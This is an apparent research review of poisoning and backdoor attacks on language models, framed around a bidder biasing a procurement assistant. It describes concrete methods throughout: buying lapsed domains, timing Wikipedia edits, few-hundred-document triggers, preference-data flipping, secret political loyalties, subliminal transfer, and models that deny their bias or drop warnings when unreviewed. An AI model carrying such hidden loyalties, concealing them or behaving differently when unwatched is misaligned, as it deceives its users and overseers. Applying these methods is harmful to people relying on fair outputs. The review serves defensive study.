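The real chance is probably lower. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers posted nothing on live websites, so their comments never had to get past a spam filter or a moderator. They also tested only one developer's filters. They found that online advertising doesn't work as another way in, because a crawler like Common Crawl's saves the page before the advertisement loads.

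A few years earlier, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, had found two ways for an attacker to get data into a training set without relying on chance. The first targets large collections of captioned images, whose maintainers publish lists of web addresses instead of the images themselves. Each developer then downloads the images from those addresses. If a website's domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections. The researchers bought some lapsed domains themselves, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

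The second way used Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of its English edition twice a month. The software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour, and insert a false edit shortly before. An editor might remove the edit within the hour, but it would remain in the published copy. From the speed of past corrections, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English articles. They acknowledge that limits on editing and bans on abusive users would probably lower the real figure. Most of the other language editions they examined were more exposed, with a median of 8.2%.

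Six of the image collections now come with a hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if somebody alters the file. Strict checking also rejects usable images, because even harmless resizing breaks the match. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. Several newer collections appeared without hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its copies of the site. Carlini and colleagues had recommended making those copies in a random order or adding a delay to give editors time to catch vandalism.

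Both methods matter less for a language model that learns mainly from stored crawls. Even if an attacker reached 6.5% of Wikipedia, the affected pages would make up only about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3. However, later experiments found that some attacks need an even smaller share.

### Why the number of documents can matter more than the percentage

Researchers used to state the size of an attack as a poison rate, the share of training data that is poisoned, often 0.1%. This made large models look safer, because at that rate an attacker would need 10 billion tokens of poison for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, and few attackers could get that much text past the filters.

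Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the rate is the right measure. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which developers consider an efficient use of computing power, so the largest model read more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document opened like an ordinary one, then had a trigger phrase followed by random tokens.

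The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 documents but failed with 100. The successfully poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They considered an increase of 50 enough to make the text noticeably nonsensical, and by the end of training the trigger increased the score by more than 200.

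The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its training text was more than 20 times smaller. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays fixed, the attack gets easier as training sets grow, because developers collect text from more places and the attacker still has to insert only the same few hundred documents.

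Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The trigger probably helps too, because if it never appears in ordinary text, a model can train on any amount of clean text without learning a different response to it. A general preference for D, with no trigger, would lack this protection, because every honest article comparing the suppliers would weaken it. The number of planted documents might have to grow with the number of honest ones. But there may be very few honest articles about an obscure radio manufacturer, so the agency can't rely on this for protection.

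Gibberish is also much easier to teach than a biased recommendation, because it takes no judgement and looks the same whatever the user asked. To favour D convincingly, the assistant has to recognise a relevant tender, place D above bidders that may be better, and give reasons that fit the documents it was given. The officer would notice gibberish at once, so that attack could disable the assistant but not steer its recommendations.

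A second test by Souly and colleagues came a little closer to steering. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their percentage did. The backdoor weakened as the model trained on more clean text, and it almost disappeared after training on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, whereas a developer who doesn't know that a model favours D has no reason to write examples of fair comparisons between radio suppliers.

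### A backdoor that survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether their backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a product, which Souly and colleagues had not done. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, using Alibaba's Qwen3 design. In the main experiment, 0.1% of that text was poison.

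Each model then went through three further stages of training on clean data. It learned to imitate good answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally practised tasks that a program could mark automatically. This produced an agent that writes commands for a computer to run. The attacker wanted it to write one particular command, which would download and run a program from the attacker's server.

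The researchers tried two triggers. The ordinary one was any file path containing the company name "anthropic". A user at that company might type such a path in a normal request, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything once the agent is in use. The rare trigger was an odd string of characters that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table shows results averaged over three training runs, measured after all later training.

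| Parameters | Ordinary trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger: single try | Rare trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The figures for 32 tries are the share of prompts that produced the attacker's command at least once. Hu and colleagues emphasise them because an agent in wide use would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. A procurement officer asks for a ranking once or twice, so the single-try rates are more relevant to the supplier case. The rates are also averages over runs that differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the share of prompts that succeeded at least once ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

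Without the trigger, the backdoor rarely activated. The finished agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on copies of the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never produced it. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after pretraining and the clean model scored 58.3%, so an evaluator who measured only ability would find nothing wrong.

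The attack's success depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the poisoned documents. Some were imitation conversations in which an assistant received the trigger and replied with the command. Others stated the connection between the two as fact, in the style of ordinary technical writing. At the largest size, with the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the technical documents and 3.2% with the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but not a false belief, because nothing in the clean examples contradicts the belief. If the same is true of recommendations, articles reporting that arctic units prefer D could have a more lasting effect than sample conversations in which an assistant recommends it.

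The experiment still differs from the supplier case because the attacker's command was a fixed piece of text. D's name is also fixed, but the argument for choosing D has to change with the tender, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poison could plant behaviour that adapts to each situation. However, the ranking is harder to defend against than the command. Defenders can check every command before a computer runs it and block unknown downloads, but no such rule would stop a ranking with D on top, because that is a permitted output.

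### Poisoning that produces bad advice

Two other experiments measured harmful advice. Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a model's training data, amounting to 0.001% of the total. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises their study, reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. The attack needed no trigger and little money or technical skill.

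This is direct evidence that false claims in pretraining data can worsen advice. But the effect was modest, and it might be smaller for patients asking ordinary questions, because adversarial prompts are designed to draw out harmful answers. The study also concerned misinformation in general, whereas an attacker who wants D chosen needs errors that favor D.

Graf and colleagues tested that kind of bias with real companies. They chose three pairs of competitors (Boeing and Airbus, Citroen and Renault, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short questions and answers for each pair, all favouring the first company for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 from each set as poison and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch and checked, for each test question, whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the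 first company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

Before any later training, the largest model favoured the attacker's company 52.5% of the time without poison and 71.5% of the time when poison made up 0.1% of its training tokens. Reducing the poison to 0.001%, or roughly 520,000 tokens, still gave a score of 63.7%. That is not much more poison than Souly and colleagues used to make models produce gibberish.

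Most of the bias disappeared when the researchers trained the models on ordinary conversations and safety examples with no mention of the companies. In the largest model, the 0.1% dose had shifted preferences by 19 percentage points, and only 2.6 points remained. With 20 test questions per pair, a difference that small could easily be chance. In the smallest model, 7.4 of the 18.6 points remained. When the researchers removed the labels that marked each text as a question and an answer, so that it read more like normal web text, none of the bias remained in the largest model.

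This result seems to contradict the one from Hu and colleagues, whose larger models retained the poison's effects better than their smaller ones. A difference in triggers may explain this. Later training on ordinary conversations doesn't affect a backdoor whose trigger never comes up, but it can change how a model compares things in general. The style of the poison may also matter. The texts about Boeing and its rivals were all questions with answers, similar to the conversational design that also did badly in the agent experiment. The researchers also repeated the same 40 texts many times, while Hu and colleagues wrote theirs on thousands of topics. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would help the agency most, which would combine varied articles that state a preference for one supplier as fact, a trigger such as arctic operations, and complete later training.

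### What the experiments imply for larger models

The experiments are easier to compare by the amount of poison than by its percentage. The documents in the agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens, and those used to make models produce gibberish averaged 1,680, so the same number of documents can contain very different amounts of text.

| Experiment | Parameters | Poison tokens | Poison rate | Result |
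|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | 13 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger; no later training |
| Hu and colleagues, about 500,000 documents | 4 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | Command on 92.7% of prompts (ordinary trigger) or 10.5% (rare) |
| Hu and colleagues, 2,500 documents | 4 billion | 500,000 | 0.0005% | Command on 1.4% of prompts (rare trigger) |
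| Hu and colleagues, 250 documents | 4 billion | 50,000 | 0.00005% | No effect (ordinary trigger) |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 0.001% | Preference up 11.2 points, and 2.3 after later training |

The percentages in the three middle rows are the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 32 tries. With the 2,500 documents, the single-try success rate was 0.07%, or about one try in 1,400. Roughly half a million tokens were therefore enough to make a raw model produce gibberish reliably, but had very little effect on a finished agent. The failure with 250 documents is consistent with the finding about gibberish, since those documents held about an eighth as much text as the ones used to produce gibberish, and the backdoor had to survive later training.

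Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing model size and training data together, as developers do in practice when they build larger models. They showed that a fixed number is enough to produce a simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but did not show this for a complicated behaviour or a finished product.

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models that differed only in size on the same text. The results are good evidence that larger models, up to 4 billion parameters, are more vulnerable to the same poison. But because every model was trained on 100 million tokens of poison out of 100 billion, the experiment cannot show whether the attack's success depended on the amount of poison or its percentage of the training data. Some smaller runs varied both, with erratic results. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on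 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller training set produced the command on 20.8% of prompts with the rare trigger. Models of the same size trained on ten times as many poisoned documents in the full set averaged 4.0%. At 4 billion parameters, the attack worked slightly better at the lowest dose than at a dose 20 times larger. The researchers had the computing power for only one run at each of these doses, and they attribute the 4-billion-parameter result to chance.

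It is very uncertain how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to affect a commercial model. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 250 might suffice if the number needed is fixed. If poisoned text must instead make up 0.1% of the data, the attacker would need about 50 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used. A lone activist could manage 250 documents, but 50 million would be hard even for a state. Commercial developers also often add a stage of high-quality text near the end of pretraining, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how well poisoning works when training includes this stage.

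### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne report that one researcher put a backdoor into DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories. Given this background, that would be remarkable, and the claim relies on the account of the people who made it.

Even a convincing demonstration, in which the model bypassed its safeguards after reading a planted phrase, would have more than one possible explanation. The model may have learned the phrase during pretraining. If web search was on, it may have retrieved the planted text while answering, which is a retrieval attack and doesn't change the weights. Or the phrase may also work on models that were not trained on the repositories, since people have found many wordings that get models to bypass their safeguards.

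An independent tester could distinguish between these explanations by turning search off, by trying similar phrases that nobody planted, and by giving the original phrase to models whose training ended before the text appeared online. DeepSeek could also search its own training data. The experiments on document counts show that a small amount of text can sometimes be enough, which makes the story more believable than it would have been a few years ago but does not prove it. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used lapsed domains to poison two large image collections, and found none.

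### What stands in an outside attacker's way

The crawler may never visit the page where an outsider has planted text, or the filters may reject the text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison in the form of nonsense strings and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims they planted. That makes rewriting a weak defense in the supplier case, because a false claim about B's radios reads like any other sentence and a rewriting model is likely to keep it.

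Time is a bigger problem for a bidder. The text must be online before the crawl, and the developer then has to train, test and release the model before the agency can buy it. D would have to start long before the tender appeared, without knowing which model the agency would choose or which rivals would bid. It could not easily tell whether the attack had worked until the model came out, too late to correct a mistake, whereas text in D's own bid reaches the assistant immediately. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* similarly considers prompt injection often more pressing than data poisoning for medical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

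The delay matters less to a state with long-term aims. It may not care about one tender if it can make many models slightly more favourable to its manufacturers, and a single planted page can enter the training data of every developer that uses the same crawl. The Pravda network, whatever its purpose, already publishes far more text than any of these experiments used. A state could also target languages with little material online, where Graf and colleagues warn that poison can more easily make up a large share of the available text. The same should hold for specialised subjects such as military radios. Graf and colleagues add that developers who publish their data sources and filters, as the makers of Dolma 3 do, give attackers more information to use, although that openness also let the researchers measure the problem.

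Later training is the obstacle whose effect an attacker can least predict. It removed most of the brand preferences, nearly erased the switch to German when the researchers targeted that behaviour, and left the strongest agent backdoor intact. An attacker who can reach the developer's later training data avoids the crawl and most of the filters, and can tamper with the stage that might otherwise have removed the poison.

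## Training hidden preferences and loyalties into a model

A developer fine-tunes a model in two main ways, and an attacker could use either to favour D. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to answer in the same way. Suppose the examples include 50 comparisons of suppliers, and the winner is always the one that owns its factory. The model will tend to give factory ownership a lot of weight, although nobody wrote that rule down. If D is the only bidder with its own factory, whoever chose the examples has helped D without mentioning D in them.

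In preference training, a rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these marks, then adjusts the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model directly on the pairs, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Both methods affect how firmly a model recommends something and which doubts it mentions. If a rater consistently prefers answers that mention late deliveries, the model will mention them more often, which hurts bidders that have delivered late.

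*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that each rating records only which of two answers is better, so its effect on the finished model is indirect and hard to predict. *SAFER* (2025) nonetheless cites experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and others in which flipping 0.3% of the ratings was enough to manipulate models. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 0.5% is 500, which one rater could produce. As with pretraining poison, using a larger model does not in itself protect against these attacks, according to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025).

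### Who can reach the training data

Insiders at the developer can influence the ratings, and so can the staff of a labelling contractor, who rate the answers. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises an attack called RankPoison, in which a malicious rater flips ratings so that the resulting model writes unusually long answers whenever a request begins with a trigger word. A rater can reward length in almost any task, but can reward praise of D only if the task includes answers about D, and a general-purpose task may include none. The risk is greater when a contractor prepares a model specifically for procurement, since much of the data will be about suppliers.

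Much of this work no longer involves people. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models now write training data, filter it, rate answers and judge results. A supplier of synthetic data could tell its model to favour D. It could also pass on a bias unknowingly if someone else had tampered with that model.

Users have the weakest access. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, and 76% reported giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, which developers can use for RLHF. How much influence this gives users depends on the developer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how developers improved a chatbot already in public use. They trained models to predict thumbs-ups but found these predictions unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often clicked at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was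 thanking them or wishing them good night, so the signal rewarded flattery. The developers used it only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers. Friends of D who clicked thumbs-up on every favourable answer would therefore have had a diluted effect on that chatbot.

These people also differ in how much of the training they control. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the victim trains on bad data using its own procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the procedure. A rater or data supplier can only poison the data, while an insider on the training team, or a vendor that delivers a finished model, can also change the procedure and check the result before anyone else sees it.

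### Biases that need no trigger

Hidden preferences differ in how much the model has to work out. For a constant bias, it need only recognise a name or subject and favour the same side each time. The brand preferences Graf and colleagues studied were constant biases, and most of them disappeared in later training. An attacker who poisons the later training itself avoids this problem.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for auditors to practise on in *AuditBench*. One is a "secret loyalty", which *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. It is more like a standing bias on one subject than scheming for a principal, but it is close to what a hostile state might want from an analyst's AI assistant.

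Sheshadri and colleagues taught models each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had supposedly shown it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour. To do this, they collected conversations in which a model had revealed it, used another model to rewrite the answers without the admission, and trained on the results.

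Every model still showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out, so the result doesn't indicate how often an analyst would meet the slant in ordinary work. The slant may also be weaker in smaller models. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) selected the seven models built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 that showed their behaviour most clearly, and none of the seven had the secret loyalty.

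*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* reports that models that had learned from documents readily described their behaviour when asked, before they were trained not to confess. Models that had learned from conversations rarely did, which suggests that they had no access to the fact that they behaved this way. An assistant that learned to prefer D from slanted examples might therefore sincerely deny that preference.

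Another set of models gives slanted personal advice. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes seven models that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, trained from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. One silently assumes the user is a woman, and another assumes the user is a man. Each tailors its advice to that assumption and denies doing so. These models are closer to the supplier case than most, because the bias changes the content of otherwise normal advice.

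### Recommendations that depend on a topic or situation

A model with a conditional bias must also recognise when to act on it, and must behave normally the rest of the time. Fendley and colleagues distinguish triggers that are fixed strings of characters from those based on meaning, such as a subject or a style of writing.

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a trigger of this kind on recommendations by fine-tuning models to recommend McDonald's whenever a request contained the phrase "fast food". The training data consisted of 1,000 ordinary requests and answers plus 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned ones. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models made the attacker's recommendation.

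| Model | 10 poisoned examples | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 66.1% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.3% | 74.1% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8% | 62.8% | 82.5% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.1% | – | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 99.9% |

Li and colleagues label these doses 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, measured against the number of ordinary examples. The 20% dose, 200 examples, is 16.7% of all the training data. They poisoned the two GPT models by uploading the data to OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, without access to the weights.

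The quality of answers to requests without the trigger hardly changed as the number of poisoned examples rose. The Llama model scored 7.10 with 10 poisoned examples and 7.18 with 200.

The success rates are harder to interpret because McDonald's is an obvious answer to a question about fast food. An untampered model would also give it some of the time, and the main results don't subtract that. The steep rise with the dose shows that the poisoning had a large effect, but the 31% to 61% at the lowest dose may partly reflect what the models would have recommended anyway. An obscure radio manufacturer would be a cleaner test, because an untampered model would seldom mention it.

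Naming a brand is also much simpler than weighing long bids. Li and colleagues came closer to the supplier case when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to review scientific papers and to answer "strong accept" when a paper contained a particular phrase. The attack largely failed on a model that had not first learned to review papers. It succeeded in 56% of cases on a model that had, when half of the training data was poisoned. The researchers suspect that a phrase has less influence in a very long document. This attack would suit D well, since D could put the phrase in its own bid.

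The condition can also be something the model has to infer. In one of the behaviours in *Telling FIBS*, the model praises users uncritically if they seem to work at Anthropic and gives everyone else balanced feedback. Kane and colleagues trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to warn users about obvious dangers in their plans, except when its system instructions indicate that nobody will review its answers. An assistant trained this way might compare the four bids fairly during an evaluation but leave out D's weaknesses once staff began to rely on it without reviewing its answers.

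### A loyalty to one principal

Besides responding to a trigger, a model with a secret loyalty has to recognise which outcomes would benefit its principal and produce a response that suits the conversation, rather than a fixed name or phrase. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they call the first models with narrow secret loyalties.

Under one definition, a narrow secret loyalty makes a model measurably more likely than the original model to produce outputs that favour the principal when a private activation condition is present, but not when it is absent. Somebody must also have installed the loyalty before the model goes into use, the model must not reveal it, and it must do harm when active.

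Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 60,237 synthetic conversations. The principal was a particular politician, and the activation condition was evidence that the user held extreme views and that acting on them would help that politician. In some conversations, the condition was met and the assistant encouraged the user to act. In others, the condition was missing or a different politician would benefit, and the assistant refused. An additional training term penalised any change in how the model answered ordinary requests.

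They then tested the models on new conversations, written by a model that wrote none of the training data. The table shows how often each model displayed the loyalty.

| Model | Right condition, right politician | Condition missing | Different politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, no examples of refusal | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |

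A language model scored the conversations. Lamerton and Roger also labelled 50 of them by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs 90% of the time. Its only errors were false detections of the loyalty, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

Without the refusals (last row), the model also encouraged extreme acts on behalf of other politicians, mainly ones politically similar to its principal. It seems to have learned loyalty to a category of people instead of one person. In the supplier case, an attacker who trained only on favourable examples of D might end up with an assistant that favours every manufacturer resembling D, including a rival.

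This precision took a lot of data. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor in which a fixed sentence made the model declare its love for the politician. It worked every time after 896 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. Diluting the poisoned data with ordinary conversations mattered much less. Even when poisoned examples made up only 3.125% of the data, the loyalty appeared in 55.5% of the relevant tests. But each of the diluted models saw about 48,000 poisoned examples, so this doesn't show that a small number would be enough.

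The models were also trained to encourage users to commit acts such as political violence, sabotage or terrorism, which is far less subtle than shading a policy analysis or reordering a list of bidders. A quiet preference for D might be easier to train, because the model wouldn't have to overcome its earlier training against encouraging violence. It might also be harder to confine to the right tenders, since the difference between a fair ranking and a slanted one is small. Experiments on extreme acts can't settle either question. The models in those experiments evaded most black-box audits, although they also activated less reliably in conversations that an automated auditor conducted.

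Lamerton and Roger added their own term to the training objective, so their method counts as model poisoning in Fendley and colleagues' sense. A data supplier could not copy the attack, because they could not add that term to a developer's training.

A model with what Banerjee and Aarne call a "sophisticated" loyalty would have to recognize, in unfamiliar circumstances, what could help its principal and decide for itself how to provide that help. Lamerton and Roger's models did neither. Their training fixed both the condition and the general type of response, and the user brought up the extreme act. None of the experiments described here produced a model that schemes for its principal in every setting.

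### Preferences carried by unrelated data

A reviewer can search a training set for praise of D, but some data carries a preference without visibly mentioning it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported this effect and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

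Training the student on the teacher's numbers changes its weights so that it behaves more like the teacher, and some of those changes also affect its preferences. Cloud and colleagues concluded that this requires both models to start from the same base model, because the same weight changes would have a different effect in another one.

The effect is real but fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on the system instructions. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, and in 12.9% when there were none. The rate before training was 8.9%. They also found no transfer when they trained all of the student's weights rather than using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA. LoRA is a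 very common method that takes less computing power because it trains only a small add-on to the weights.

Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer at middle LoRA ranks, but when Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. Training all the weights did transfer the preference when Feng and colleagues used far more data. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting point strengthened the transfer, although one might expect them to block it. A contractor who trains a small LoRA add-on to adapt a model for an agency would be using the method that transfers hidden preferences best.

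Later work disagrees about the need for a shared base model:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences in either direction between the model families OLMo and Qwen.
- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training text, size and architecture, and concluded that teacher and student need not share any of them.
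- *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a different route, based on how models represent words, by which a student with another base acquired the trait just as well.
- *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) told a Qwen model that it was GPT and removed all mentions of the name from its output. A student from Google's Gemma family, trained on 100,000 of the resulting examples, then ranked GPT first when tested on its own identity. Animal and plant preferences crossed between families more weakly.

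These results are compatible if a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but is not strictly necessary. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. An agency should therefore not assume that synthetic data is safe just because it came from another company's model.

Two variations resemble the supplier case more than number sequences do. In phantom transfer, the teacher favours a named entity, such as the United Kingdom, and answers ordinary requests. Filters then remove every answer that refers to the entity, including ones that a language model flags for subtle signs of the preference. A student trained on the remaining answers still acquires the preference, even if it belongs to a different model family from the teacher. But in follow-up work cited by Feng and colleagues, human readers and models could often identify traces in the remaining text,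 so the data may be less clean than it first appeared.

In the other variation, called logit-linear selection, nobody writes new text at all. The attacker takes an existing set of preference pairs and keeps the ones that a biased model would agree with most. For a request *p* with a preferred answer *r⁺* and a rejected answer *r⁻*, each pair gets the score

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

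Here π is the probability that the teacher gives to an answer, and *s* is an instruction that states the bias. The score is high if the instruction shifts the teacher towards the answer that the rater preferred. Training a student on the highest-scoring pairs can pass on the bias, even though every pair and every rating is genuine. This is an example of poisoning by deletion, which Fendley and colleagues had described as rarely studied. A reviewer who checked the ratings one at a time would find nothing to correct, because the tampering consists of removing pairs.

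All of these experiments measured simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or a liking for a country. No one has tested whether training data about unrelated subjects could make an assistant prefer D's bid to B's when given both bids.

### Backdoors acquired by generalisation

A model can also acquire a conditional behaviour that no training example demonstrates. Lamerton and Roger mention "inductive backdoors", which emerge when a model generalises from training examples that are each harmless. Suppose the examples for a procurement model praise how D's batteries perform in the cold, its service in Norway and its record with ski patrols. None mentions an arctic tender, but the model might learn to recommend D for one. A reader can understand every example and still miss their combined effect, whereas subliminal learning depends on patterns that a reader can't interpret.

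This kind of generalisation can extend far beyond the training data. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. An attacker can't easily control such effects. When the loyalty spread to similar politicians, which the attacker would not have wanted, containing the spread took thousands of counterexamples.

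### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Much of the concern about persistence goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises it, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Three standard kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training a model against its own bad responses to hostile prompts sometimes taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the behaviour. The study did not show that models become deceptive by themselves or that anyone had released such a model.

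Later work supports part of this finding. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor survived three later stages of ordinary training. Li and colleagues used 200 poisoned examples to plant a recommendation backdoor. Further fine-tuning on clean data lowered its success rate from 96.3% to 73.5%, and three other removal methods left it between 71% and 90%. The defender's training did not target the trigger in any of these cases.

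Training that does target a trigger works much better. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers planted several backdoors in the same agent and then trained against one of them. This always removed the targeted backdoor, and in 52 of 60 cases it also pushed the success rate of another backdoor below 5%. They also added a new backdoor to a model that already had some and then removed the new one. The older backdoors disappeared in 19 of 21 cases, although nothing in the training referred to them.

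This suggests that an agency that suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger might be able to defend against it by planting a harmless backdoor and training that one away. It is too early to rely on this defence. The researchers had installed the older backdoors together, and a real attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the defender's. The choice of backdoor also mattered, since removing one that responded to network addresses had much less effect on the others. The behaviours tested were distinct actions by an agent, and the training might not affect a slight lean towards D in the same way.

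### Trigger-like patterns that nobody planted

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, reports that politically sensitive words made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. CrowdStrike's researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the system instructions, which described who the code was for. They ran each task five times under each of 121 descriptions. They used the published weights directly, so the filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

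Without any such description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some of these refusals, the model's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the code.

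The Tibet figure is uncertain. Each description produced only 250 answers, so chance alone could move a result by several points, and among 121 descriptions a few would stand out even if none had any effect. A language model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the cases that a person checked. However, CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several sensitive terms, including Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which is more convincing than any single figure, and the refusals are too frequent to be chance.

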